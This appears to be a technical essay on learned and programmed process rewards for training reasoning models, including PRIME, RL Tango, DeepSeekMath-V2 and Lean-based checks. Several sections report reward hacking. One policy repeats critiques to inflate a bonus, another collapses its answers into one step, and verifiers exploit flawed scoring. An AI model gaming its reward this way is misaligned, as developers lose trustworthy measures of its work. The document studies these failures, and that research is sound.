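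In mathematics, step labels have one practical advantage over preferences, which is that a program with the correct final answers can produce them without human judgement. But developers who have those answers can also reward correct solutions directly, as DeepSeek did. For them, a retrained PRM mainly offers better credit assignment, and each step label requires generating about four rollouts' worth of tokens. PRIME, a method that alternates between updating a PRM and updating the policy, avoids this extra generation because it doesn't need step labels.

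## Reward models that are updated alongside the policy

If a reward model learns from every batch of rollouts, developers don't have to notice hacking, pause the run and retrain. But it can only learn that often from labels that training already produces. In mathematics and programming, a program already grades every rollout, and PRIME, the method Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), uses those grades to update the reward model. Like DeepSeek in its R1 paper, they say that steps are hard to define and that collecting new step labels during a run costs too much.

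### How PRIME derives step scores from final answers

PRIME's scorer is an ordinary language model, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for a token $y_t$ compares the probability that the scorer gives it with the probability that a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the earlier tokens. Since every token gets a reward, nobody has to decide where a step ends.

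The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer, $r_\phi(y)$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ converts into a probability that the answer is right. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary PRM, but with one label for the whole answer, the program's grade $r_o$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

PRIME sets $\beta$ to 0.05. For the scorer to assign a 1,000-token answer a 90% probability of being correct, the answer's total score must be about 2.2. This means that, on average, the scorer must give each token a probability about 1.045 times the reference model's.

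This loss depends only on the total, but it also determines what a partial answer is worth. Under both models, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. It follows that the rewards up to token $t$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_\phi(y_i) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[ e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \right]$$

where the average covers every way the reference model might finish the answer. A partial answer's score is therefore a kind of average of the scores of its possible endings, similar to a Monte Carlo step label but without the sampling. With a small $\beta$, the best endings dominate. If two equally likely endings score 0.5 and 0, the partial answer scores 0.47 instead of 0.25. In this respect it resembles *Math-Shepherd*'s hard label, which marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds.

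The formula guarantees that partial scores agree with whole-answer scores, but not that either is correct. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the method for training the scorer on complete answers and then using it to score incomplete ones. There is limited evidence on whether step labels would help. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this way of training a PRM, found that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no improvement. The scorer could have already learned the information in the labels, or the labels could have been too noisy to help.

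### A round of training with PRIME

In PRIME, the scorer, the reference model and the policy all start as the same model, so every token's reward is zero at first. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions and a program grades them. For programming questions, the grade is the share of test cases the code passes. PRIME then drops questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy, calculates the token rewards, updates the scorer on the grades and then updates the policy.

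The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ combines the learned rewards with the program's grade:

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{\,s-t}\bigl[r_\phi(y_s^i) - b^i\bigr] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

$K$ is the number of answers to the question, and $b^i$ is the average token reward in the other answers. If one of four answers is right, the grade adds 1 to that answer's advantage and subtracts about 0.33 from the advantage of each of the others. The learned rewards then raise or lower the advantages of individual tokens.

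Cui and colleagues point out that the token rewards have the form of potential-based shaping. But as with CRM, the final potential is the scorer's rating of the whole answer, so the shaping guarantee doesn't hold and a policy can still gain reward by exploiting the scorer's errors. Protection against hacking has to come from updating the scorer and from the program's grade.

### What PRIME gained and what it cost

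Cui and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked examples. The resulting model averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. The table shows averages after 240 steps of reinforcement learning with four algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline they subtract.

| Algorithm | Program's grade only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO (mean of the other answers) | 36.9 | 41.0 |
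| REINFORCE (no baseline) | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME helped in every case, but the gain with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, was less than half the gain with RLOO. With RLOO, training with PRIME took 40% as many steps as training without it to reach the same rate of correct answers. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, or 28% longer (the paper's text gives 24%), so the run reached that rate in about half the time.

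PRIME's percentage overhead is lower when answers are long, because generating them takes up more of each step. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it was about 18%. If the overhead were 18% to 28% on R1-Zero's $202,000 run, PRIME would add between $36,000 and $57,000. Labelling 26 small batches with *Math-Shepherd*'s method would cost a similar amount, about $38,000, but PRIME would update the scorer on every batch. Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of partial answers by sampling. Over 96 steps, PRIME took 1.2 hours and VinePPO took 13.9, and PRIME was slightly more accurate.

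The scorer can also be smaller than the policy. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% accuracy on mathematics tests when trained with scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger fixed reward models were clearly harder to exploit. Size may matter less when the scorer is constantly updated, since it only has to be accurate on the policy's current answers.

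To test whether the updates matter, the team trained a separate PRM on 500,000 additional examples and used it both with and without further updates. They measured how often each version scored a right answer above a wrong one (one minus the selection error). The fixed PRM started out accurate but got steadily worse as the policy trained, while the updated one improved and led to a better policy. The best results came from a scorer that began with no reward-model training, which the team attributes to the fact that it learned only from the policy's own answers.

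This is good evidence that a scorer needs updating, but the comparison measured verdicts on whole answers, so it doesn't show that the token rewards identified the right steps.

PRIME's longest comparison ran for 800 rounds, or 3,200 policy updates, without a KL penalty. Accuracy kept rising and stayed higher than in the run without PRIME. The comparison had about a third as many updates as R1-Zero, which is long enough to count against the idea that learned step rewards soon ruin training. It doesn't refute DeepSeek's claim about PRMs as the main reward, because PRIME's reward always included the program's grade.

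PRIME also works without the worked examples. A policy trained directly from the base model improved much faster than one that was first trained to imitate them, and within 32 steps it beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model. However, it levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because its answers had become too similar.

PRIME also needs a way to grade every answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as applicable only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, although PRIME's programming reward allows partial credit. The paper's method trains a similar scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task, so it requires only a judgment of which attempt went better.

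### Training a verifier that explains its verdicts

PRIME's scorer produces scores without explanations. *RL Tango* (2025), from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, replaces it with a language model that writes a short assessment of each step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. This verifier is not given the known answer. It receives a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with a program's check of the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Its training uses no human labels for individual steps.

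The policy's advantage is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$A = (1 - \alpha)\,A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{step}}$$

In Tango, the outcome part of the reward comes from the program. For the step part, each step in a solution of $K$ steps earns $1/K$ if the verifier approves it and $-1/K$ if not. Dividing by $K$ should remove any reward for padding, but Tango then subtracts the group's average step reward from every step before adding them up, which introduces a bias toward short solutions. For example, if a group has one solution with two steps and one with ten, and the verifier approves every step, both solutions initially total 1. The average step reward is 1/6, so after the subtraction the short solution gets +2/3 and the long one gets −2/3. An early version of PURE had a similar flaw, and its policy learned to write everything as one step.

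Tango limits the damage from hacking by giving the verifier little weight. With GRPO, this weight, $\alpha$, starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, which the paper says reduces the risk of hacking later in training. The verifier keeps learning throughout, so Tango does not seem to rely on updating alone.

Training alternates three policy updates with one verifier update. At first most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to label every solution wrong. To prevent this, the team weighted each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as a wrong one.

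After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the program's grade alone. It matched the GRPO run's final accuracy on 500 MATH problems after 60 updates. This saves less compute than the number of updates suggests, because the verifier has to generate a written assessment of every step in every rollout.

*RL Tango* also reports a higher average than PRIME, 49.5% against 44.8%, with the same base model and data. Most of that lead comes from three problems in the 2025 AIME and four in a 40-question contest. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the errors that people have marked in solutions, and its score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. Tango's verifier scored 43.9, and the PRM that PRIME's developers trained in advance scored 35.1. So a verifier can learn a good deal about judging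 steps from final answers alone.

The paper argues that written verdicts are harder to exploit than PRIME's scores because they vary from one sample to the next, but randomness alone offers little protection. Training responds to the average reward, and a bad step that the verifier approves 70% of the time still receives $0.4/K$ on average.

One test compared an updated verifier with a frozen one on the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. The policy did best with the updated verifier. With the frozen one, it made no progress for 20 steps and ended up doing worse than plain GRPO. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the test shows the harm of a bad verifier more than the harm of an outdated one.

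The verifier can also earn the full reward with faulty reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to count the whole numbers $n$ for which an expression containing $\log n$ is real. It answered 1,000, but the correct count is 901. The verifier rightly rejected the solution, but its explanation faulted one step on the grounds that $n$ can't lie between 0 and 1, when the step was about values of $\log n$. It still earned the reward for correctness because its verdict matched the program's check.

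### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the return of a learned verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a method that addresses this problem. DeepSeek wanted to train a model to write proofs, which it had left out of R1's mathematics data. According to the paper, models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs.

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from contests and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The team trained the verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then give its own grade $s'$. The reward for that grade was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's grade.

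A verifier trained this way could receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws it cited. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems in an analysis were real and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades were no less accurate. Part of that increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly without their being better.

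The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of its own proof. If both follow the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's grade for the proof. $R_Z$ measures how closely the policy's own grade matches the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. A policy that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

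As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. The team automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, also several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis finds a real problem, it gets a 1. Other proofs go to experts or are left out.

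This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure requires generating a lot of text. For example, with eight analyses per proof and four checks of each analysis, labelling a proof takes 40 generated texts if every analysis reports a problem.

More analyses help only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, eight analyses all miss it 43% of the time and 64 analyses only 0.1% of the time. If it never detects the flaw, the proof gets a 1 however many analyses it writes, and the next verifier is trained to treat such proofs as correct. Choudhury's PRMs had a related problem. They all overrated the same behaviour, so their disagreement did not reveal the error.

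Human experts graded the final results, so success didn't depend on the verifier's scores. They judged that the model had solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest. These results required a large search, with 64 analyses of each initial proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. If the policy had mainly learned to fool the verifier, the experts would probably have rejected some of its highest-scoring proofs.

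*DeepSeekMath-V2* is therefore strong evidence that a learned scorer can supply the main reward for reasoning, and it comes from the company that had called hacking inevitable. But the verifier grades whole proofs, so by the definitions used here it is an outcome reward model, though one that writes explanations with its scores. It avoids two of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, because no one has to define a step or label each one. DeepSeek still had to retrain the verifier, but automated most of the labelling.

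*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the R1 paper placed the failed PRM attempts early in that project, so the company's earlier verdict was also less final than it sounds.

### MetaRM and the repeated critiques

A correct final answer is especially weak evidence of good reasoning when there are only two options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by a team at Alibaba, trains a policy that is itself a judge, which compares two replies by writing critiques and then choosing the better one. The policy can choose correctly half the time by guessing, and the team found that even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons were bad in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

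The team therefore added a reward for critiques that make the same main points as a human's. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, measures the similarity. A correct choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the similarity is above 0.5, and a wrong choice earns 0. Few datasets include human critiques, so a learned scorer called MetaRM predicts the bonus for those that don't. The team updates MetaRM at every training step.

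A fixed MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but got worse during training, while the updated version stayed accurate. With scoring and generation running at the same time, the whole method made each step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for one with 32 billion. The smaller model's accuracy averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, against 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its individual scores don't add up to that.)

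When the team trained for longer, the critiques became extremely long, and the bonus kept rising while the share of correct choices fell. The policy had learned to repeat the same critique. Updating MetaRM couldn't prevent this if the similarity measure it learned from also rewarded repetition. In response, the team instructed the language model that calculates the measure to check for repeated arguments first.

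An earlier version of the measure had failed in a similar way. It measured what share of the human's points appeared in the policy's critique, so the policy learned to make as many points as possible. Even before the policy was trained against it, the final measure agreed with the researchers' own labels on only 42 of 49 test critiques.

### A policy that judges its own answers

DeepSeek has since extended learned judges beyond proofs. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's June 2026 technical report, still uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaces reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, which judges answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its other skills.

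Using one network as both policy and judge removes much of the engineering burden described in R1, because there is no second model to load and the judge changes whenever the policy does. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the weights of a separate judge of the same size would take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The shared judge still has to write out its assessments, which takes longer than producing a number. Liu and colleagues list this delay among the main drawbacks of written judgements, but they also find that models that reason better tend to judge better, which supports sharing one network.

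*DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as "highly robust" and says the method needs only a small set of human annotations. It gives no measurement of hacking alongside that description. Using the same network to write and judge also creates a risk, because a model that misses a mistake while writing may miss it again while judging. The untrained proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had this weakness and approved its own flawed proofs. Training with the help of a separate verifier and expert grades reduced the problem.

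DeepSeek also changed where learned rewards enter training. For R1, it used them near the end of the last round of reinforcement learning. For V4, it trained specialist models with reinforcement learning and replaced the later mixed round with distillation, in which the final model learns to imitate the specialists. The final model therefore doesn't train directly against a judge at that stage, though it could still copy flaws that a specialist learned by training against one.

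### Errors that updating cannot correct

Suppose again that a scorer gives top marks to any solution containing a certain phrase. A fixed scorer rewards the phrase for the rest of the run. PRIME keeps updating its scorer, so if solutions with the phrase are often wrong, their scores fall within a few updates. But if the phrase helps the policy guess the right answer without sound reasoning, the program grades those solutions as correct, and each update makes the scorer reward the phrase more.

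Updating the reward model removes only the exploits that the source of its labels can detect, and the policy can still learn the others. Alibaba's repeated critiques are the clearest example. Label quality therefore matters more than how often the reward model is updated.

PRIME and Tango get their labels from programs that can check the answer to every training question. Adding a learned scorer speeds up learning on those questions, and the extra compute it needs looks modest compared with Monte Carlo labelling. These methods address DeepSeek's objection to retraining mainly on tasks where DeepSeek could already use such programs as the reward instead of a learned model.

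*DeepSeekMath-V2* and *DeepSeek-V4* extend learned rewards to tasks without an answer key, where developers need them most. Labels for these tasks depend on human judgement and, increasingly, on the model's own judgement, so people still have to check some of the model's highest-scoring work.

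## How stage checks computed by a program work

PRIME and Tango train their scorers on the results of a program that checks only the final answer. For some tasks, stage checks can also compare each intermediate result with known truth or a fixed rule. These stage checks have no trained parameters, so they don't need retraining when the policy's behavior changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such programs symbolic verifiers and gives exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples.

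### Building checks for a small task

Suppose a policy is given a table of shipments and must work out the total weight, in kilograms, of those that left in March. Three shipments did, weighing 120 kg, 200 lb and 80 kg, so the answer is 290.7 kg.

The developer first splits the task into stages that each leave a result a program can read. Here the policy has to select the records, convert the units, compute the total and report it. "Understand the question" would not work as a stage because it leaves nothing to test. The prompt has to make the policy write the record numbers, converted weights and total in fixed places so the program can find them.

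Each stage then needs a correct result or a rule to check against. For this task, a short reference program can run the same query on the table and save the result of each stage. One test compares two sets of record numbers, ignoring their order. Another converts the weights and allows a difference of 0.1 kg, so that 90.7 and 90.72 count as the same answer.

The designer must also choose what the later checks compare against. If the conversion check uses the true March weights, one wrongly selected record makes every later stage fail, even if the policy converted and added correctly. If it uses the weights of the records the policy selected, each check tests only its own stage. That gives better credit assignment but also lets a wrong answer pass most of the checks.

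### Additive and gated credit

The developer must also decide how the passes combine. Let $c_k$ be 1 if a rollout passes check $k$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that stage. Additive credit counts every pass. Gated credit counts a stage only if the rollout also passed all the earlier ones:

$$R_{\text{additive}} = \sum_{k} w_k\, c_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gated}} = \sum_{k} w_k \prod_{j \le k} c_j$$

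The table shows four rollouts of the shipment task. Each stage has a weight of 0.25, and the checks use the policy's own earlier results.

| Rollout | Select | Convert | Total | Report | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Includes a February shipment | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0.75 | 0 |
| Adds up wrongly | pass | pass | fail | pass | 0.75 | 0.50 |
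| Reports the total in pounds | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With additive credit, all three wrong answers get 0.75. Converting, adding and copying a number are easy for a language model, so a policy that never learns to select the right records could still get 0.75 on every question. Gating prevents this, but it doesn't lower the reward for the last rollout, which passes three stages in order and then gives a wrong answer. The developer can lower that reward only by giving the last stage more weight or by making credit for the other stages depend on passing it.

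Gating also makes later stages harder to learn. If a policy passes each check half the time, independently of the others, only one rollout in eight passes the first three. In a group of 16, only about two rollouts would provide any information about reporting, whereas all 16 would with additive credit. Gating also makes sense only when later stages depend on earlier ones, because the order of independent stages is arbitrary.

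With either rule, the policy can learn from questions it always gets wrong. If only the final answer is rewarded, every rollout on those questions scores zero, and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. Practitioners sometimes start with a sum and make it stricter later. Verma recommends making a multi-part reward conditional on correctness once the policy has hacked it.

### Proof assistants

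Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematical proofs, comes close to providing a ready-made stage check. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. In a proof about every whole number, for example, the tactic `intro n` fixes an arbitrary number $n$ and leaves the statement about that $n$ to prove. Lean tests each tactic as it runs and logs any errors. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. The tests apply rules of logic and accept any valid route, so nobody has to know the intermediate results in advance.

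*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) bases its reward only on a format check and whether Lean accepts the whole proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) also uses Lean's results for individual tactics. If a proof succeeds, every tactic in it scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. This is a form of gating, since a tactic after the first error gets the lower score even if Lean reports no error in it.

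The method takes each tactic's score and subtracts the share of the group's proofs that succeeded. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If a quarter of the proofs succeed, the addition is +0.75 for a tactic in a successful proof, −0.30 for a sound tactic in a failed proof and −0.35 for a faulty one. Most of the signal still comes from whether the whole proof succeeded. The addition is never positive for sound tactics in failed proofs, so the model gains nothing by padding a failed proof with true but useless steps.

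Kim and Yun used 10,000 examples to train STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes Lean proofs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts on MiniF2F, a set of mostly contest problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises.

| Reward | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
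| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Whole proof and tactics, no first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Whole proof and tactics, first-error rule | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The first-error rule added between 0.7 and 1.2 points in every column, which is not much larger than the variation between evaluations. Tactic scores without the whole-proof reward hardly helped, with 56.8% on MiniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet after 64 attempts. The extra scoring added almost no computation because Lean already had to run to check the whole proof.

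Whether Lean accepted a proof also depended on a time limit, which the team set at 15 seconds. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because too many proofs ran out of time, but limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit favours shorter proofs, which generalise better. The limit therefore affects the reward, and a proof that fails on a slow machine might pass on a faster one.

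Lean can also check parts of an answer to a question in ordinary language. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of facts and rules. Each answer considers the three possibilities in separate sections, and the "true" and "false" sections include Lean proofs. Each section has its own reward, which applies only to its tokens, and all three share a reward for the final answer. The "unknown" section has no proof check because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. For each of three models, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.8% to 6.4% higher than with the strongest alternative. Training may explain only part of this gain, since the finished system can also repair a rejected proof up to three times while answering.

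### Turning a solver into a reward

If a program can solve a task from any position, it can also grade each move. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At each position, the solver lists the moves it rates best. A move on the list scores +1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal or unreadable one −1. In Sudoku, a wrong number also scores −1.

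The best move is defined differently in each game. In Sokoban, a search finds every move that begins a shortest solution, and all of them earn +1, so the policy doesn't have to match one move the program picked from several equally good ones. In Minesweeper, the solver uses only the visible numbers to calculate the probability that each cell contains a mine. If a cell is certain to be safe, choosing a riskier one earns 0 even if it has no mine, whereas both choices would earn the same reward if only surviving the move counted.

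At each position the policy proposes four moves, and training compares each move's score with the average of the four. The game then continues from one of the best moves. Each move keeps only its own score, so the policy can't increase its return by adding moves, as it can when a PRM's scores are summed. The table shows the percentage of games won by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in tests without help from the solver.

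| Game | Before training | Reward for winning only (GRPO) | Reward for each move | Solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

VinePPO did worse than GRPO on all three games. The differences are large, but the team did not match total compute, and the reported error margins cover repeated tests of a trained model, not repeated training. Some of the gain also came from how the team collected and compared moves. With the same scores but without that procedure, the policy won 22.6% of its Sokoban games.

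The scores must be correct as well as repeatable. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the scores of +1 and 0 for a random 20% of legal moves, the win rate in Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, erasing about 60% of the improvement over the untrained model. Swapping 40% gave a win rate of 16.8%, so the exact relation between the error rate and the win rate is unclear. Even the uncorrupted scores are coarse, since a harmless detour and a push that permanently jams a box in a corner both earn 0.

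### Checking the claims in written reasoning

Some professions follow fixed procedures that divide reasoning into stages. For example, medical reviewers answer a series of questions set by guidelines to assess whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results, and a decision tree turns their answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this task. At each step, the model earned credit for choosing the right question and for giving the same answer as a stored label, and these credits were added together. It also earned a reward for reaching the correct final risk level.

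| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.9 |
| Step checks only | 40.2 |
| Final risk level only | 81.5 |
| Final risk level and a language model judging the steps | 78.2 |
| Final risk level and a medical PRM | 76.8 |
| Final risk level and step checks | 87.9 |

The paper's text describes the two learned scorers as a substantial improvement on the final-answer reward, but its results rank them below that reward. The comparison also favours the programmed checks, because they used labels made for these trials, while neither learned scorer had been trained for this task. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model, wrote those labels. The program tests whether the policy agrees with the labels, so it repeats any mistakes they contain.

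Free text needs more preparation before a program can check it. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that discusses several candidate chess moves and then picks one. They first trained the policy on 10,000 artificial examples that state each claim in a standard form, such as "Black's win rate is about 87.03%". During reinforcement learning, a program extracted the claims by pattern matching and checked them against the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

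Numerical claims get partial credit. A stated win rate earns full marks within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, nothing beyond 10 points, and a proportional amount in between. If Stockfish gives 87% and the policy writes 82%, the reward is

$$1 - \frac{5 - 0.1}{10 - 0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The total is a weighted sum of seven such scores, and the weights change during training. The policy soon learned to recognise when a move gives check, so the weight of that claim dropped from one seventh to a minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. The weight for predicting how play would continue, the hardest part, rose to 0.24. Changing the weights keeps the total additive but reduces how much reward the policy can get for passing the easy parts.

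The checks barely changed how often Qwen3-8B chose the best move, which was 53.6% with them and 53.4% with a reward for the move alone, but they made a large difference to its reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose the move it had rated highest in 96% of positions. This rose to 98% with the checks and fell to 72% without them. On grade-school mathematics, a smaller model reached about 76% accuracy either way, but 91% of its written calculations were correct with the checks, compared with 66% without.

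### Hidden and shuffled proof steps

Where a free-form proof has no intermediate results that a program can test, developers can set an exercise that does. Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, started from existing solutions and proofs. In one exercise they hide key formulas or steps, and the policy fills them in. The reward is the average match with the originals. In the other they shuffle the steps, and the policy restores the order. If $m$ of the $n$ steps end up in the wrong position, the reward is

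$$r_{\text{order}} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

The formula measures agreement with one reference order, not logical validity. Suppose the second and third steps of a six-step proof don't depend on each other. Swapping them leaves the proof valid but lowers the reward to 0.67. If the policy instead moves the first step to the end, every step is in the wrong position and the reward is 0, even though the other five steps still follow one another correctly.

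After this phase, the policy was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. Compared with ordinary training alone, average single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by about 2.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The step rewards may not explain the whole gain, because the extra phase also gave the policy more training. In the exercises, the policy is also never scored on a solution it wrote from scratch.

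### Learned and programmed scorers compared

| Property | PRM | Stage check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Stable while the weights stay fixed, but written verdicts can vary between samples | Same result every time, unless a time limit interferes |
| Training data | Labelled steps or graded answers | None, but each stage needs a rule or a true result |
| Drift as the policy changes | Accuracy tends to fall on unfamiliar text | The rule stays the same |
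| Cost per score | One pass through a neural network, or more for written verdicts | Often negligible, but seconds for a long proof |
| Errors | Spread through the weights; correcting them takes new labels and retraining | Readable in the code; a developer can edit them |
| Coverage | Any text | Only the results that the program can extract and test |
| Valid but unexpected routes | May score low if the training data had nothing similar | Pass a test of a general rule, but can fail a comparison with one reference |

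A developer can read a program to see why a step passed. This is more useful than the program's repeatability, because a frozen PRM also gives the same text nearly the same score every time.

A check that needs no training data can still take work to build. Kim and colleagues needed 10,000 examples to teach the policy a readable format, and Pronesti and colleagues needed a large model to write their labels. Programmed checks can also supply training data for learned scorers. The survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes FOVER, which uses the formal tools Z3 and Isabelle to label reasoning steps.

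The chess experiments give the best direct comparison of training time. One training step took about 610 seconds with the reward for the move alone and 630 with the checks, an increase of about 3%. Using GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning instead added about 25%. If the checks had also added 3% to R1-Zero's $202,000 run, they would have cost less than $7,000, compared with $36,000 to $57,000 for PRIME's overhead. But the chess figure excludes the time for the Stockfish analysis, which Kim and colleagues ran before training. The policy trained with the judge also reasoned worse, according to two other language models. It tended to write informal, self-questioning text, and the team suspects that the judge rewarded this style as if it were careful reasoning.

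How a check treats unexpected methods depends on what it tests. Lean accepts a valid proof even if nobody has written it before, but Yuan and colleagues' Sudoku check gives a correct number 0 instead of +1 if the solver would have filled in an easier cell first. The order check can reject a valid proof outright. Programs that compare final answers have the same problem. *VerifyBench* (2025) notes that a strict match can disagree with human judgement when the reasoning is correct but the expression is unconventional. A PRM handles unusual wording better, but it has no general rule to apply when the method is new.

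### What each kind needs over time

A PRM has to be retrained as the policy changes, which happens at every update during reinforcement learning. A stage check needs revision when the task changes or someone finds a flaw in the check. If the shipment table began to list some weights in stones, the developer would have to add a conversion rule, but would not have to change the check just because a run had gone from 1,000 updates to 10,000.

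The work of writing checks therefore grows with the number of tasks rather than the length of training. A team with 50 kinds of task and four stages in each has 200 checks to write and test before training starts. For one long run on a single kind of task, writing checks is a better choice than retraining a PRM dozens of times, but it may not be for a general assistant that handles thousands of kinds of request.

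Correcting a check during a run also changes the reward, so the developer faces some of the same questions as after retraining a PRM, such as whether to return to an older policy. But the developer can run the old and new versions on saved rollouts, list every verdict that differs and see why each one changed. A retrained PRM, by contrast, may change its score for any step, including steps unrelated to the error that prompted the retraining. Someone still has to notice the flaw first, because a policy can exploit a faulty check just as it can exploit a faulty PRM.

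### Tasks without agreed stages

DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define applies even more to stage checks than to PRMs. This is because a PRM can score any stretch of text that ends at a line break, while a stage check needs a result that a program can find and a standard to test it against.

Correct solutions to even a simple math problem often share no intermediate result. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, one person might form 50 pairs that each total 101, while another multiplies the average, 50.5, by 100. Both get 5,050, but a check for the number 101 would reject the second solution. A check that every written equation is true, like the one Kim and colleagues used for grade-school problems, would accept both. It would also accept a true equation that has nothing to do with the problem.

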